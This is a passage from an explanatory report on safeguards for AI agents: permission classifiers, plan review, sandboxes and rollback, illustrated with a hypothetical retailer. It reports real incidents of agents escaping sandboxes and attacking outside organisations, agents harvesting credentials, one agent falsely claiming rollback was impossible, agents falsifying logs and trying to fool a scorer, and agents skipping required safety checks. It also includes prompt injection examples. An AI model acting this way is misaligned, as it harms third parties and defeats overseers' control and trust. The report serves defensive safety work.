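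The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also checks tasks that an agent delegates to a sub-agent, because the sub-agent would otherwise treat the instructions as coming from the user.

### How often is automatic review wrong?

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to take a dangerous action its user hadn't authorised.

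A sample of 52 leaves a lot of uncertainty. A miss rate of 17% is about nine cases. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true miss rates that fit this result at 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample included only dangerous actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the range doesn't cover kinds of danger that nobody noticed.

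The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through. Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% matters when dangerous actions are rare. The retailer's agent takes 2,000 actions a week, so at that rate it would cause about eight false alarms a week, while it would propose a destructive action only once every five weeks. A person who checked every blocked action would see roughly 40 harmless ones for each harmful one, and approval fatigue would return. Sending blocked actions back to the agent instead of to a person avoids this.

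In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission for the action. For example, "clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed code change, but it doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, but cautions that this figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

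Later work suggests that much of the problem is what the request leaves out. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. However, 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had found. For instance, a user asked the agent to delete old files without mentioning that colleagues' files should stay.

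Adding one sentence about whose files the agent could delete, and where, cut the reviewers' miss rates to between 8% and 26%, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to stronger reviewing models didn't reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the same sentences added, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

In another test of nine models, stating the rules cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding the tools' results and details of each target, such as its owner, cut it to 1%. The researchers took the rules from the answer key, so a real user's instructions would probably be less complete. Tool results can contain an attacker's text, which is why Anthropic leaves them out. The retailer could avoid much of that risk by having the harness look up a few fixed fields, such as each record's date of birth and last order, and pass only those to the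 reviewer.

### Rules, trial runs and evidence from real use

Some automatic reviewers rely mainly on rules rather than a language model. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes one with 170 rules and an optional model for unclear cases. It can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it for review, which is also what it does if one of its own components fails. It also looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a password file, encoding the contents and sending them elsewhere. It gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test cases, and in 96.7% of another 630 after changes to the rules. The same developer wrote the rules and the 300 cases, so the results are weak evidence of how well the reviewer handles unfamiliar dangers.

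A command's text may not reveal its effects, as with the harmless-looking "diff" command that emptied a developer's database in July. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the reviewing model what changed. The copy becomes the real workspace only if the model approves. On tasks where a tool concealed its harmful behaviour, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless, while the same model blocked 61.8% when it was not shown the effects. This method works for changes to files, but not for actions such as sending an email, which can't be tried out safely.

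Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures rely on a model's grading of the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. In tests with attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, improvements to the classifier cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%.

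Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried 720 prompt injection attacks against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Auto mode accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack that uses a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions to make the agent install a second, malicious package.

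### Is it better to approve a plan?

A user can approve the agent's plan before work begins instead of approving each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people give plans more thought, although they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they found a danger.

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) interviewed ten software practitioners and found that plan review is often shallow too. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The researchers then built a system that divides a plan into sections, so users can challenge an assumption or add a test that the result must pass. In a trial with 16 developers, users felt more in control but took longer.

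An agent can carry out a good plan wrongly. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), the agent had a top-quality plan for 717 everyday tasks but carried out 235 of them wrongly. In nearly half of those failures, it chose the right actions but got a detail wrong. Models have improved since, but approving a plan to "merge the duplicate records" still doesn't confirm that the records the agent merges are duplicates.

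Plan approval is therefore best at catching a misunderstood task, and step approval is best at catching a wrong target. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends both a preview of the plan and a separate confirmation for any irreversible or ambiguous step. The retailer's manager could approve the plan to merge duplicates, and the reviewer could then check each merge that meets the existing rule on matching names and dates of birth.

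### Can agents check each other?

Agents increasingly work in teams, where they could review each other's work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this with a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model. The agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

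Programs written by a team of agents using Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those written by a single agent. With two weaker models, the gap was five points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Tests of a single agent, or of the team on a different task, are therefore a poor guide to how the team will behave.

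Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning a reviewer to each programmer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat sometimes helped.

The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and less likely to notice or fix harmful results. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the evidence was weaker for the news task.

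The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and close to it on the news task for all but one model. The experiments covered only Claude models and tested how agents balance conflicting goals, not whether they delete the wrong record. Still, the retailer could easily create the same problem if one agent found duplicates, another merged them and a third checked each merge. All three might do their jobs properly without anyone noticing that 500 customers had disappeared. One agent should be responsible for checking the whole database and be able to stop the others.

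### Which actions should wait for a person?

The table below repeats the retailer's earlier calculation with several of these results. The retailer's limit is 1 in 10,000. The tests used different actions, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the reviewers, but it shows how much the calculated result depends on the miss rate.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Retailer's risk over 13 weeks |
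|---|---|---|
| People, coding study (Anthropic) | 86.4% | 22.5 in 10,000 |
| People approving every action (Yan) | 40.4% | 10.5 in 10,000 |
| People shown combined effects (Hossain and colleagues) | 24.2% | 6.3 in 10,000 |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases (Anthropic) | 17% | 4.4 in 10,000 |
| Auto mode, coding study (Anthropic) | 11% | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| Models given full rules and target details (Yang and colleagues) | 1% | 0.3 in 10,000 |

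The case for automatic review is strongest when actions are frequent and easy to reverse. A model doesn't get tired, and a missed error does little harm if the retailer can restore the old address. When an action is irreversible, a person has some advantages. An employee may know about an unwritten rule, and can phone the customer and take responsibility for the decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review. But its study suggests that careful review is rare, so operators who ask a person to approve irreversible actions also need to make careful review likely.

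The retailer could start by having software and a model reject everything they can, leaving a person at most 20 proposals a day, or 11 minutes' work at 33 seconds each. The reviewer should see both full records and what the merge would remove, because a person repeating the model's check with the same information would probably add little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people who don't benefit from the output they approve.

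The retailer would still need to measure how often its reviewer misses something. It could mix 100 fake destructive proposals, which affect only test records, into the 1,800 or so that the reviewer sees in 13 weeks. If the reviewer missed ten, the true miss rate would probably be between 6% and 17%, which is still too high for the retailer's target but a more precise estimate than 52 cases can give. The fakes would also raise the share of bad proposals from about one in 700 to one in 19, which might keep the reviewer alert. If so, the retailer would have to keep sending them for the measured rate to remain valid.

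## What must a sandbox guarantee, and how can that be shown?

An agent that can run its own commands might find a route to the retailer's database that bypasses the reviewer. The sandbox should close such routes. A safety case needs to state exactly what the sandbox prevents and show that it was working when the agent ran.

### A guarantee about a stated harm

A sandbox must guarantee that the agent inside it cannot cause a specified harm. Under the definition in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026), external controls must put that harm beyond the capabilities the agent has inside the sandbox. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, so it also covers an agent that has made a mistake or come under an attacker's control.

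Whether an agent is sandboxed depends on the harm in question. Suppose a retailer's agent writes scripts to search for duplicate customers and runs them on a copy of the customer table. If nothing in the sandbox can reach the live database or its backups, no script can destroy a live record. But the copy contains real names and addresses, and a script could leak them if the sandbox has an internet connection.

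Someone can try to disprove a specific claim such as "nothing that runs in the sandbox can change or delete the backups", but "the agent runs in a sandbox" is too vague to test.

### What each layer stops

Operators usually build a sandbox from several layers, because each one leaves gaps.

| Layer | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits: the operating system restricts the files, functions, memory and time a program can use | A stray command that would overwrite files outside the workspace or overload the machine | One file with the wrong access setting may expose a password |
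| Container: the program gets its own view of files and the network | Code that looks for other programs or files on the same machine | Containers share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let code out |
| Virtual machine: the program gets a simulated computer with its own kernel | Most attacks on the host machine | The agent can still use any network connection the virtual machine has |
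| Network restrictions: a firewall blocks every destination that isn't on a list | Leaks to unlisted systems, and attacks on them | A listed service may pass requests on to an unlisted one |
| Credentials kept outside: a separate program adds the password as a request leaves | Theft of the password | The agent can still make a harmful request that the password allows |

Microsoft learned the value of the last three layers from its mistakes with Azure SRE Agent, a product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In the first design, the harness, the credentials and the code the agent wrote all shared one machine. During an early test, the agent's access to GitHub, a website that stores code, expired. The agent read the harness's source code, worked out how the harness obtained credentials, and asked a researcher to complete a login. It then saved the new credentials for later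 use.

Microsoft now runs each agent's code in its own small virtual machine rather than a container, because containers share the host's kernel. Programs inside the machine never hold a real credential, only a placeholder, and a proxy outside swaps in the real one when a request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination.

This arrangement doesn't protect secrets that arrive as ordinary data. In another of Microsoft's cases, an agent found a password in a customer's code and repeated it in its report. It also stored the password in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before that output reaches the model.

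### Why a useful sandbox has openings

A sandbox with no connections would be easy to defend, but the agent inside couldn't receive a task or return a result. Most work also requires other connections. Programming agents, for example, often have to install software packages written by other people.

OpenAI tried to let agents safely get packages from the internet in the sandboxes it used for training and testing. The agents had no direct internet connection, but an internal service downloaded packages for them. Their isolation therefore depended on that service as well as on the sandbox.

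An agent may also use an opening in the sandbox for something its designer never considered. Microsoft asked an agent to interpret a screenshot without giving it a tool for reading images. The agent found a free text-recognition website and uploaded the picture, which the prompt prohibited but the network allowed. The upload was a sensible way to do the task, but it would have disclosed private data to a third party if the screenshot had come from a real customer.

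### How authority leaves the sandbox

A result must eventually leave the sandbox and change something outside it. An agent crosses what Wang calls the activation boundary when it gains the ability to cause the specified harm. Starting an agent and authorising it to act are separate decisions. For example, a main agent could start ten sandboxed helpers, compare their results and let only one of them act.

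Wang's proposal gives all the agents on a task a single, shared risk allowance:

1. The operator sets a limit, δ, on the probability that the task causes the specified harm.
2. When an agent asks to act, a program outside its control calculates an upper bound, a, on the chance that this action causes the harm.
3. If a is more than what remains of the allowance, the program refuses. Otherwise it deducts a and authorises that one action, with exactly those details.
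4. A refused request costs nothing. A retry counts as a new action, and the program deducts its risk again.

The program keeps the sum of the bounds for successive actions, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …, at or below δ. The chance that at least one action causes harm can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it can't exceed δ either. This holds even when several actions fail for the same reason, whereas the retailer's earlier calculation was based on its safeguards failing independently. An agent can pass part of its allowance to a helper, but it then keeps only the rest.

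Suppose the retailer sets δ at its limit of 1 in 10,000 over 13 weeks, and its reviewer approves 20 merges or deletions a day, or 1,820 in all. Dividing δ equally allows each change a risk of about 1 in 18 million. Restores fail once in 1,000 attempts, so the retailer would have to show that at most 1 in 18,000 approved changes is destructive. By its earlier figures, the rate is about 1 in 6,400, which would use up the allowance after 32 days. The program would then refuse further merges and deletions until the next period, which would annoy staff but keep the retailer within its limit.

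All of this depends on the bounds being correct, and Wang doesn't explain how to obtain them. A bound based on average risk can be too low. If half of all requests are harmless and the other half each have a risk of 2r, the average risk is r. But if agents request authority only for the riskier half, each request has a risk of 2r. The bound must account for how requests are selected, and Wang warns that a trained monitor's score doesn't do this by itself.

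Deducting risk from the allowance only when an agent acts leaves more room for exploration. In one of Wang's simulations, the allowance covered only five helpers if each used some of it from the start. When only the chosen helper used any, the best number of helpers was 14, and the average result, after a deduction for running them, improved from 0.697 to 0.737.

Another calculation concerns agents that create more agents. If each acting agent starts m helpers on average, and a share s of them gain authority, it produces R = m × s new acting agents. Suppose each acting agent has a 0.5% chance of causing harm:

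| New acting agents per acting agent (R) | Chance that the whole group causes harm |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% |

When R is above 1, the group may grow forever, and if it does, even tiny risks add up to near-certain harm. With R at 1.4, cutting each agent's risk to 1 in 100,000 still leaves a 51.1% chance of harm. Real groups of agents stop growing at some point, and their failures aren't independent, so these percentages aren't predictions for any actual system. Even so, an operator whose agents each try to start three helpers should probably authorise fewer than one in three of them, to keep R below 1.

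### Four tests with an open internet connection

Wang's calculations assume that the sandbox works. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered that sandboxes they had relied on did not.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers. The model gets a fictional target and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from it. In the tests that went wrong, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact the connection was open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew this until Anthropic searched its records in July. By September, Anthropic had found four incidents in which models entered real systems:

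- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, and stopped when it realised they were real.
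- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models appeared to believe everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

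Containment failed under either explanation. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) recounts press reports of similar incidents involving Google's Gemini, which entered the systems of three real organisations in May during tests that Irregular ran. Google said the model stopped in all three cases, but by then it had already gained access. Google has published no technical report, so the details are less certain.

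### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's sandbox failed even though the company had tested it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

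OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but agents that shared the package service could leave each other messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A claim that an agent is "isolated" therefore has to state what it is isolated from. Separate tests are needed for isolation from the internet, the host machine and other agents.

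OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage weren't aware of how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
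| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents found new routes to the internet and to one another | None until an alert on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the behaviour to tasks that the agents couldn't complete. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but went along with other agents that were already doing it.

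OpenAI says a main cause of the attack was the agents' search for solutions online. METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the text they needed to submit, but expected the program to also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

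METR's investigators had access to about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, but their investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The explanation of why containment failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

### How to measure isolation

Anthropic's partner had a sandbox that didn't match its description, and OpenAI's sandbox had flaws that nobody knew about, so an operator has to look for both problems. Raftari argues that the operator should test a claim of "no internet access" by measurement before and during every run. The paper's proposed framework for doing this is untested, but most of its parts address a failure that occurred in one of these incidents.

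The simplest evidence is a connection test run from inside the sandbox, using the same account and tools as the agent. The test should try to reach the internet, the live systems, the host machine and other agents, both directly and through every service the agent is allowed to use. The operator should also open a connection on purpose and confirm that the test detects it, because a broken test can give the same result as a closed network.

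A test last month doesn't show that a sandbox's internet connection is closed today. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Checking a sample afterwards, as Anthropic generally did before, is much weaker. Only six of the 141,006 runs in its first review had entered real systems, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one. The full review missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, because it left out some runs that had internet access. A later scan of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

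Configuration checks don't find unknown flaws. To look for these, Anthropic recommends instructing the model to try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model fails every time, that is useful but limited evidence that the sandbox is secure. After 300 independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, so a test with 20,000 runs could produce 200 escapes. Agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did, may escape even more often.

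A second barrier that does not depend on the first is therefore necessary. On 9 July an OpenAI agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but a separate network control still blocked its first attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got round that control through the package service. OpenAI's new design puts one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can reach, so that none provides a way round both sets of controls.

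Decoy credentials can reveal an escape attempt early. An operator might leave a fake administrator password in the sandbox and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. No legitimate task needs the password, so false alarms should be rare. But an unused decoy doesn't prove that the agent has found nothing else.

An alarm also has to stop the run. OpenAI's warnings in May and June reached people who let the work continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But 30 minutes is too long to prevent some harms. The coding agent that deleted a founder's database and backups took nine seconds. Anthropic's new monitor blocks an attempted escape before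 the tool call runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

Monitors shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its actions. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. In the OpenAI incident, agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records that METR examined, mostly in small tests. Logs from a firewall that the agent can't reach are better evidence of where its requests went.

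### The retailer's sandbox

The retailer can run its agent's scripts in a virtual machine with a copy of the customer table and no internet connection. The database login stays outside, in the harness. The only way to change a live record is through the harness's tools, such as the one that proposes a merge. The retailer could support its containment claim with the following evidence:

| Evidence | What the retailer does | Possible defeater |
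|---|---|---|
| Connection test | Tries to reach the live database, the backups, the internet and other company systems from inside | A service that nobody listed can pass requests on |
| Configuration check | Compares the settings with an approved version before each job, and cancels the job if they differ | The approved version contains the mistake |
| Decoy credential | Leaves a fake backup password in the sandbox | The agent finds a real password first |
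| Independent blocking | Switches off the first firewall in a rehearsal and repeats the connection test | Both firewalls use the same faulty list of permitted addresses |
| Alarm | Attempts a forbidden connection without warning staff, and times how long the job takes to stop | The agent could do the damage in less time |

Some gaps are far more serious than others. Suppose that in one job in 100, a configuration mistake lets the agent's scripts reach the live database directly. If every destructive action in those jobs bypassed the reviewer, the risk would rise only from 2.9 to 3.1 in 10,000, because the retailer could still restore most of the records. If the mistake also exposed the backups, and each destructive action removed both copies, the risk would be about 260 in 10,000. The retailer should therefore test the route to the backups most thoroughly.

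The retailer may also have several agents that it considers separate. If they all read and write the notes on customer records, one agent's mistaken note could lead the others to delete the same accounts. Giving each agent its own copy of the table would prevent this while they work, but the retailer would still have to check the notes before adding them to the live records.

Finally, some duplicates will be impossible to settle from the available information, so the agent needs a way to stop, and the retailer should accept "I can't tell" as a completed task. Anthropic tells its testing partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. It also recommends phrasing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than stating that there is no internet access, which may turn out to be false.

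### When the task lies outside the sandbox

Containment does little to ensure that an action is right once the agent has permission to take it. Microsoft told an agent to shut down certain virtual machines, but only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead without stealing a credential or escaping containment. Microsoft currently requires a person to approve every change its agent makes to live systems, and blocks deletions altogether.

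Some tasks need the internet connection that a sandbox would remove. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. When a task requires such access, the operator can still limit which sites the agent reaches and what it does there, but can't claim that the agent is isolated from the outside world.

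The retailer's agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its scripts can delete every record in the sandbox without hurting anyone, and the retailer can start again from a fresh copy. But a merge only helps customers if it changes the live database, and no connection test can show whether two records belong to the same person. The sandbox ensures that every merge passes through one program outside the agent's control, so that program can save both original records before it combines them.

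## Which actions can be undone, and how does rollback work?

If the program saves both records before each merge, the retailer can reverse a wrong merge in seconds. It can't take back an email sent to the customer about the merge, because rollback restores only the retailer's own records, not other systems or people's memories. The safety case therefore has to classify the agent's actions by how completely the retailer could repair their effects.

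### Restore, compensate or neither

The retailer can restore some things exactly, such as a file an agent has edited, if someone kept the old version. Even trivial jobs need that copy. An agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*).

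Other actions can't be erased, and the best remedy is a compensating action, which offsets their effects. The usual example is a refund, which restores the customer's balance but leaves two payments in the bank's records instead of none.

Some actions cannot be undone. If a retailer's agent emails a customer's medical details to a stranger, the retailer can apologise and ask the stranger to delete the message, but the stranger will still know what it said.

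The same action may become harder to repair as time passes and more people see its effects:

| Action | Soon afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Copy the old version back | Colleagues have built on the new version, so copying the old one back destroys their work |
| Making a payment | Cancel it before the bank sends it | Ask for the money back, if the recipient still has it |
| Sending a password to the wrong person | Delete the message before anyone opens it | Change the password and find out what the reader did with it |

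Preparation can make an action easier to undo. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *GoEX* that undoing an action often depends on how much access the operator has. A company with full control of its database can restore a deleted row, but it has less control over an email service such as Gmail. The harness can still undo an email deletion if it saves a copy of each email before deleting it.

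An agent's assessment of what it can undo is unreliable. In a blog post, Vanlightly recounts how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database and then told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data.

### GoEX: check the result, then undo it

GoEX was an early attempt to build undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. Patil and colleagues argue that people find it hard to judge code before it runs and that checking the result is often much easier, so they propose letting the agent act first and having a person review the outcome. This is acceptable only if the person can undo a bad result or the damage is small enough to tolerate.

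GoEX uses permissions to limit the damage from actions that nobody can undo. A user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but refuse to give it access to a bank account. Saving the whole system after every action would use a lot of computing resources, so Patil and colleagues suggest grouping related actions and saving a checkpoint after each group.

Checking an agent's actions afterwards avoids many of the approval prompts that people stop reading, but it works only if someone checks in time. Patil and colleagues warn that feedback may come late, after other work has built on the mistake. If the retailer discovers a wrong merge after a month, the combined record may contain a month of orders from two customers, and someone has to work out which customer placed each order.

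### Snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a sandbox that takes one before any risky command:

1. Software sorts each command. It runs commands that only read, blocks those on a list of destructive ones, and treats the rest as uncertain.
2. Before an uncertain command, it copies the workspace.
3. It runs the command, which returns an exit code when it finishes. Zero means success, and any other number means failure.
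4. If the command failed, the software restores the copy. If the command succeeded, the software keeps the changes and deletes the copy.

In December 2025 Yan reported that the sandbox had blocked destructive commands in 20 out of 20 attempts and rolled back failures in 20 out of 20. The test used only ten scenarios and a tiny language model. Even if the attempts were independent, each result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

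A more serious problem is that the sandbox relies on the exit code to decide whether to roll back. A command that deletes the wrong 300 files but finishes normally returns zero, so the software keeps the deletions and discards the only copy of the files. The rollback test covered commands that failed, mistakes an operator would probably notice anyway.

The overhead is also higher than the 14.5% Yan states. The reported times rise from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39%. Copying the 250-megabyte workspace takes most of the extra time. At the same speed, copying a 250-gigabyte database would take about half an hour before each command. Some storage systems can take snapshots much faster, and Yan suggests using one in future.

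A snapshot also restores only what it covers. Programmers often rely on Git, a tool that records versions of code. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested Git in 15 trials covering five kinds of agent failure. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences from the original state, mostly because Git ignores files it isn't tracking. The work could not continue correctly after any of the restores. Adding a clean-up command removed the extra files, but three trials still failed because the agent had changed file permissions that Git doesn't fully record.

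### Transactions

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. To merge two customer records, the database has to move the order history from record 4471 and then delete the record. Without a transaction, a server crash between these steps could leave the order history moved but record 4471 still in the retailer's database.

In a transaction, the database first writes the old values and the changes to a log. The commit is when the changes become lasting and visible to others. If the server crashes, the database uses the log to restore the old values if the commit hadn't happened yet, or to finish applying the changes if it had.

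This method is decades old and very reliable, but it protects against half-finished changes, not wrong ones, and it covers only what the database controls. An agent's task might last an hour and involve two databases, a folder of files and an email to a customer.

### Staging with a delayed commit

Staging extends the same idea to a whole task. The software prepares the changes where nobody else can see them, checks them together, and only then commits them.

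Cordon, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, sends an agent's file changes to a private copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. It holds emails and other outside actions in an outbox until the end of the task. Cordon then checks the changes and messages together, using a record of where the information in each came from, and commits the task, discards it or asks a person.

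In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message for the company's chat. Each step is reasonable alone. Cordon can block the message because its record links the message to the summary and the summary to the log.

Before it commits, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to change or send. After a crash, it compares this list with what it finds and either finishes the commit or rolls it back. Each message has a unique identifier that helps prevent duplicates. If Cordon can't tell whether a message went out, it doesn't send it again. A payment agent with this rule would be much less likely to pay the same invoice twice.

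Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks that each led to a harmful action if nothing intervened. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 before the commit and detected another five too late. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon addresses, and a system that blocked everything would have scored the same. Results on harmless tasks partly address this concern. The agent completed 90.0% of one set with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and 100% of another set either way.

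Cordon's 15 rollbacks took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could continue after each one. When a person approved every request, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55. Cordon can't undo an email that has left the outbox or changes made by tools it doesn't monitor. It either blocks those tools or records that they acted outside its protection.

### Holding an action until more is known

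*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses staging mainly against prompt injection. A filter that can only allow or block an action has to decide immediately, often before it has enough evidence. Kairos can also defer the decision until just before the action becomes irreversible.

Suppose a web page tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many projects use such scripts legitimately. Kairos holds the change in a private layer and lets the agent continue. At the next save, the script tries to send a private key to an outsider. The operator's rules block the transfer, and a second model then discards the script.

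Kairos can delay a request that only needs a confirmation by giving the agent a temporary stand-in reply. But if the agent needs the actual answer to continue, the decision to allow or refuse the request has to come before it is sent. Kairos can't erase a refused action from the agent's memory, so it has to notify the agent that the action never happened.

On AgentDojo, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every uncertain action it would otherwise have deferred, the attack success rate stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks.

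Deferral was less successful on open-ended tasks under attack, where completion fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Later steps often depended on actions that Kairos was still holding. Tasks that continued past one held action succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, compared with 62% for those that continued past two or more. When an attacker rewrote each injection to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

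Hempel and colleagues ran each test once, with simulated tools connected through an adapter. They measured the real system's speed separately and found that it added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation. The attack results are therefore good evidence for the decision method but weaker evidence that the full system would hold every file change and message.

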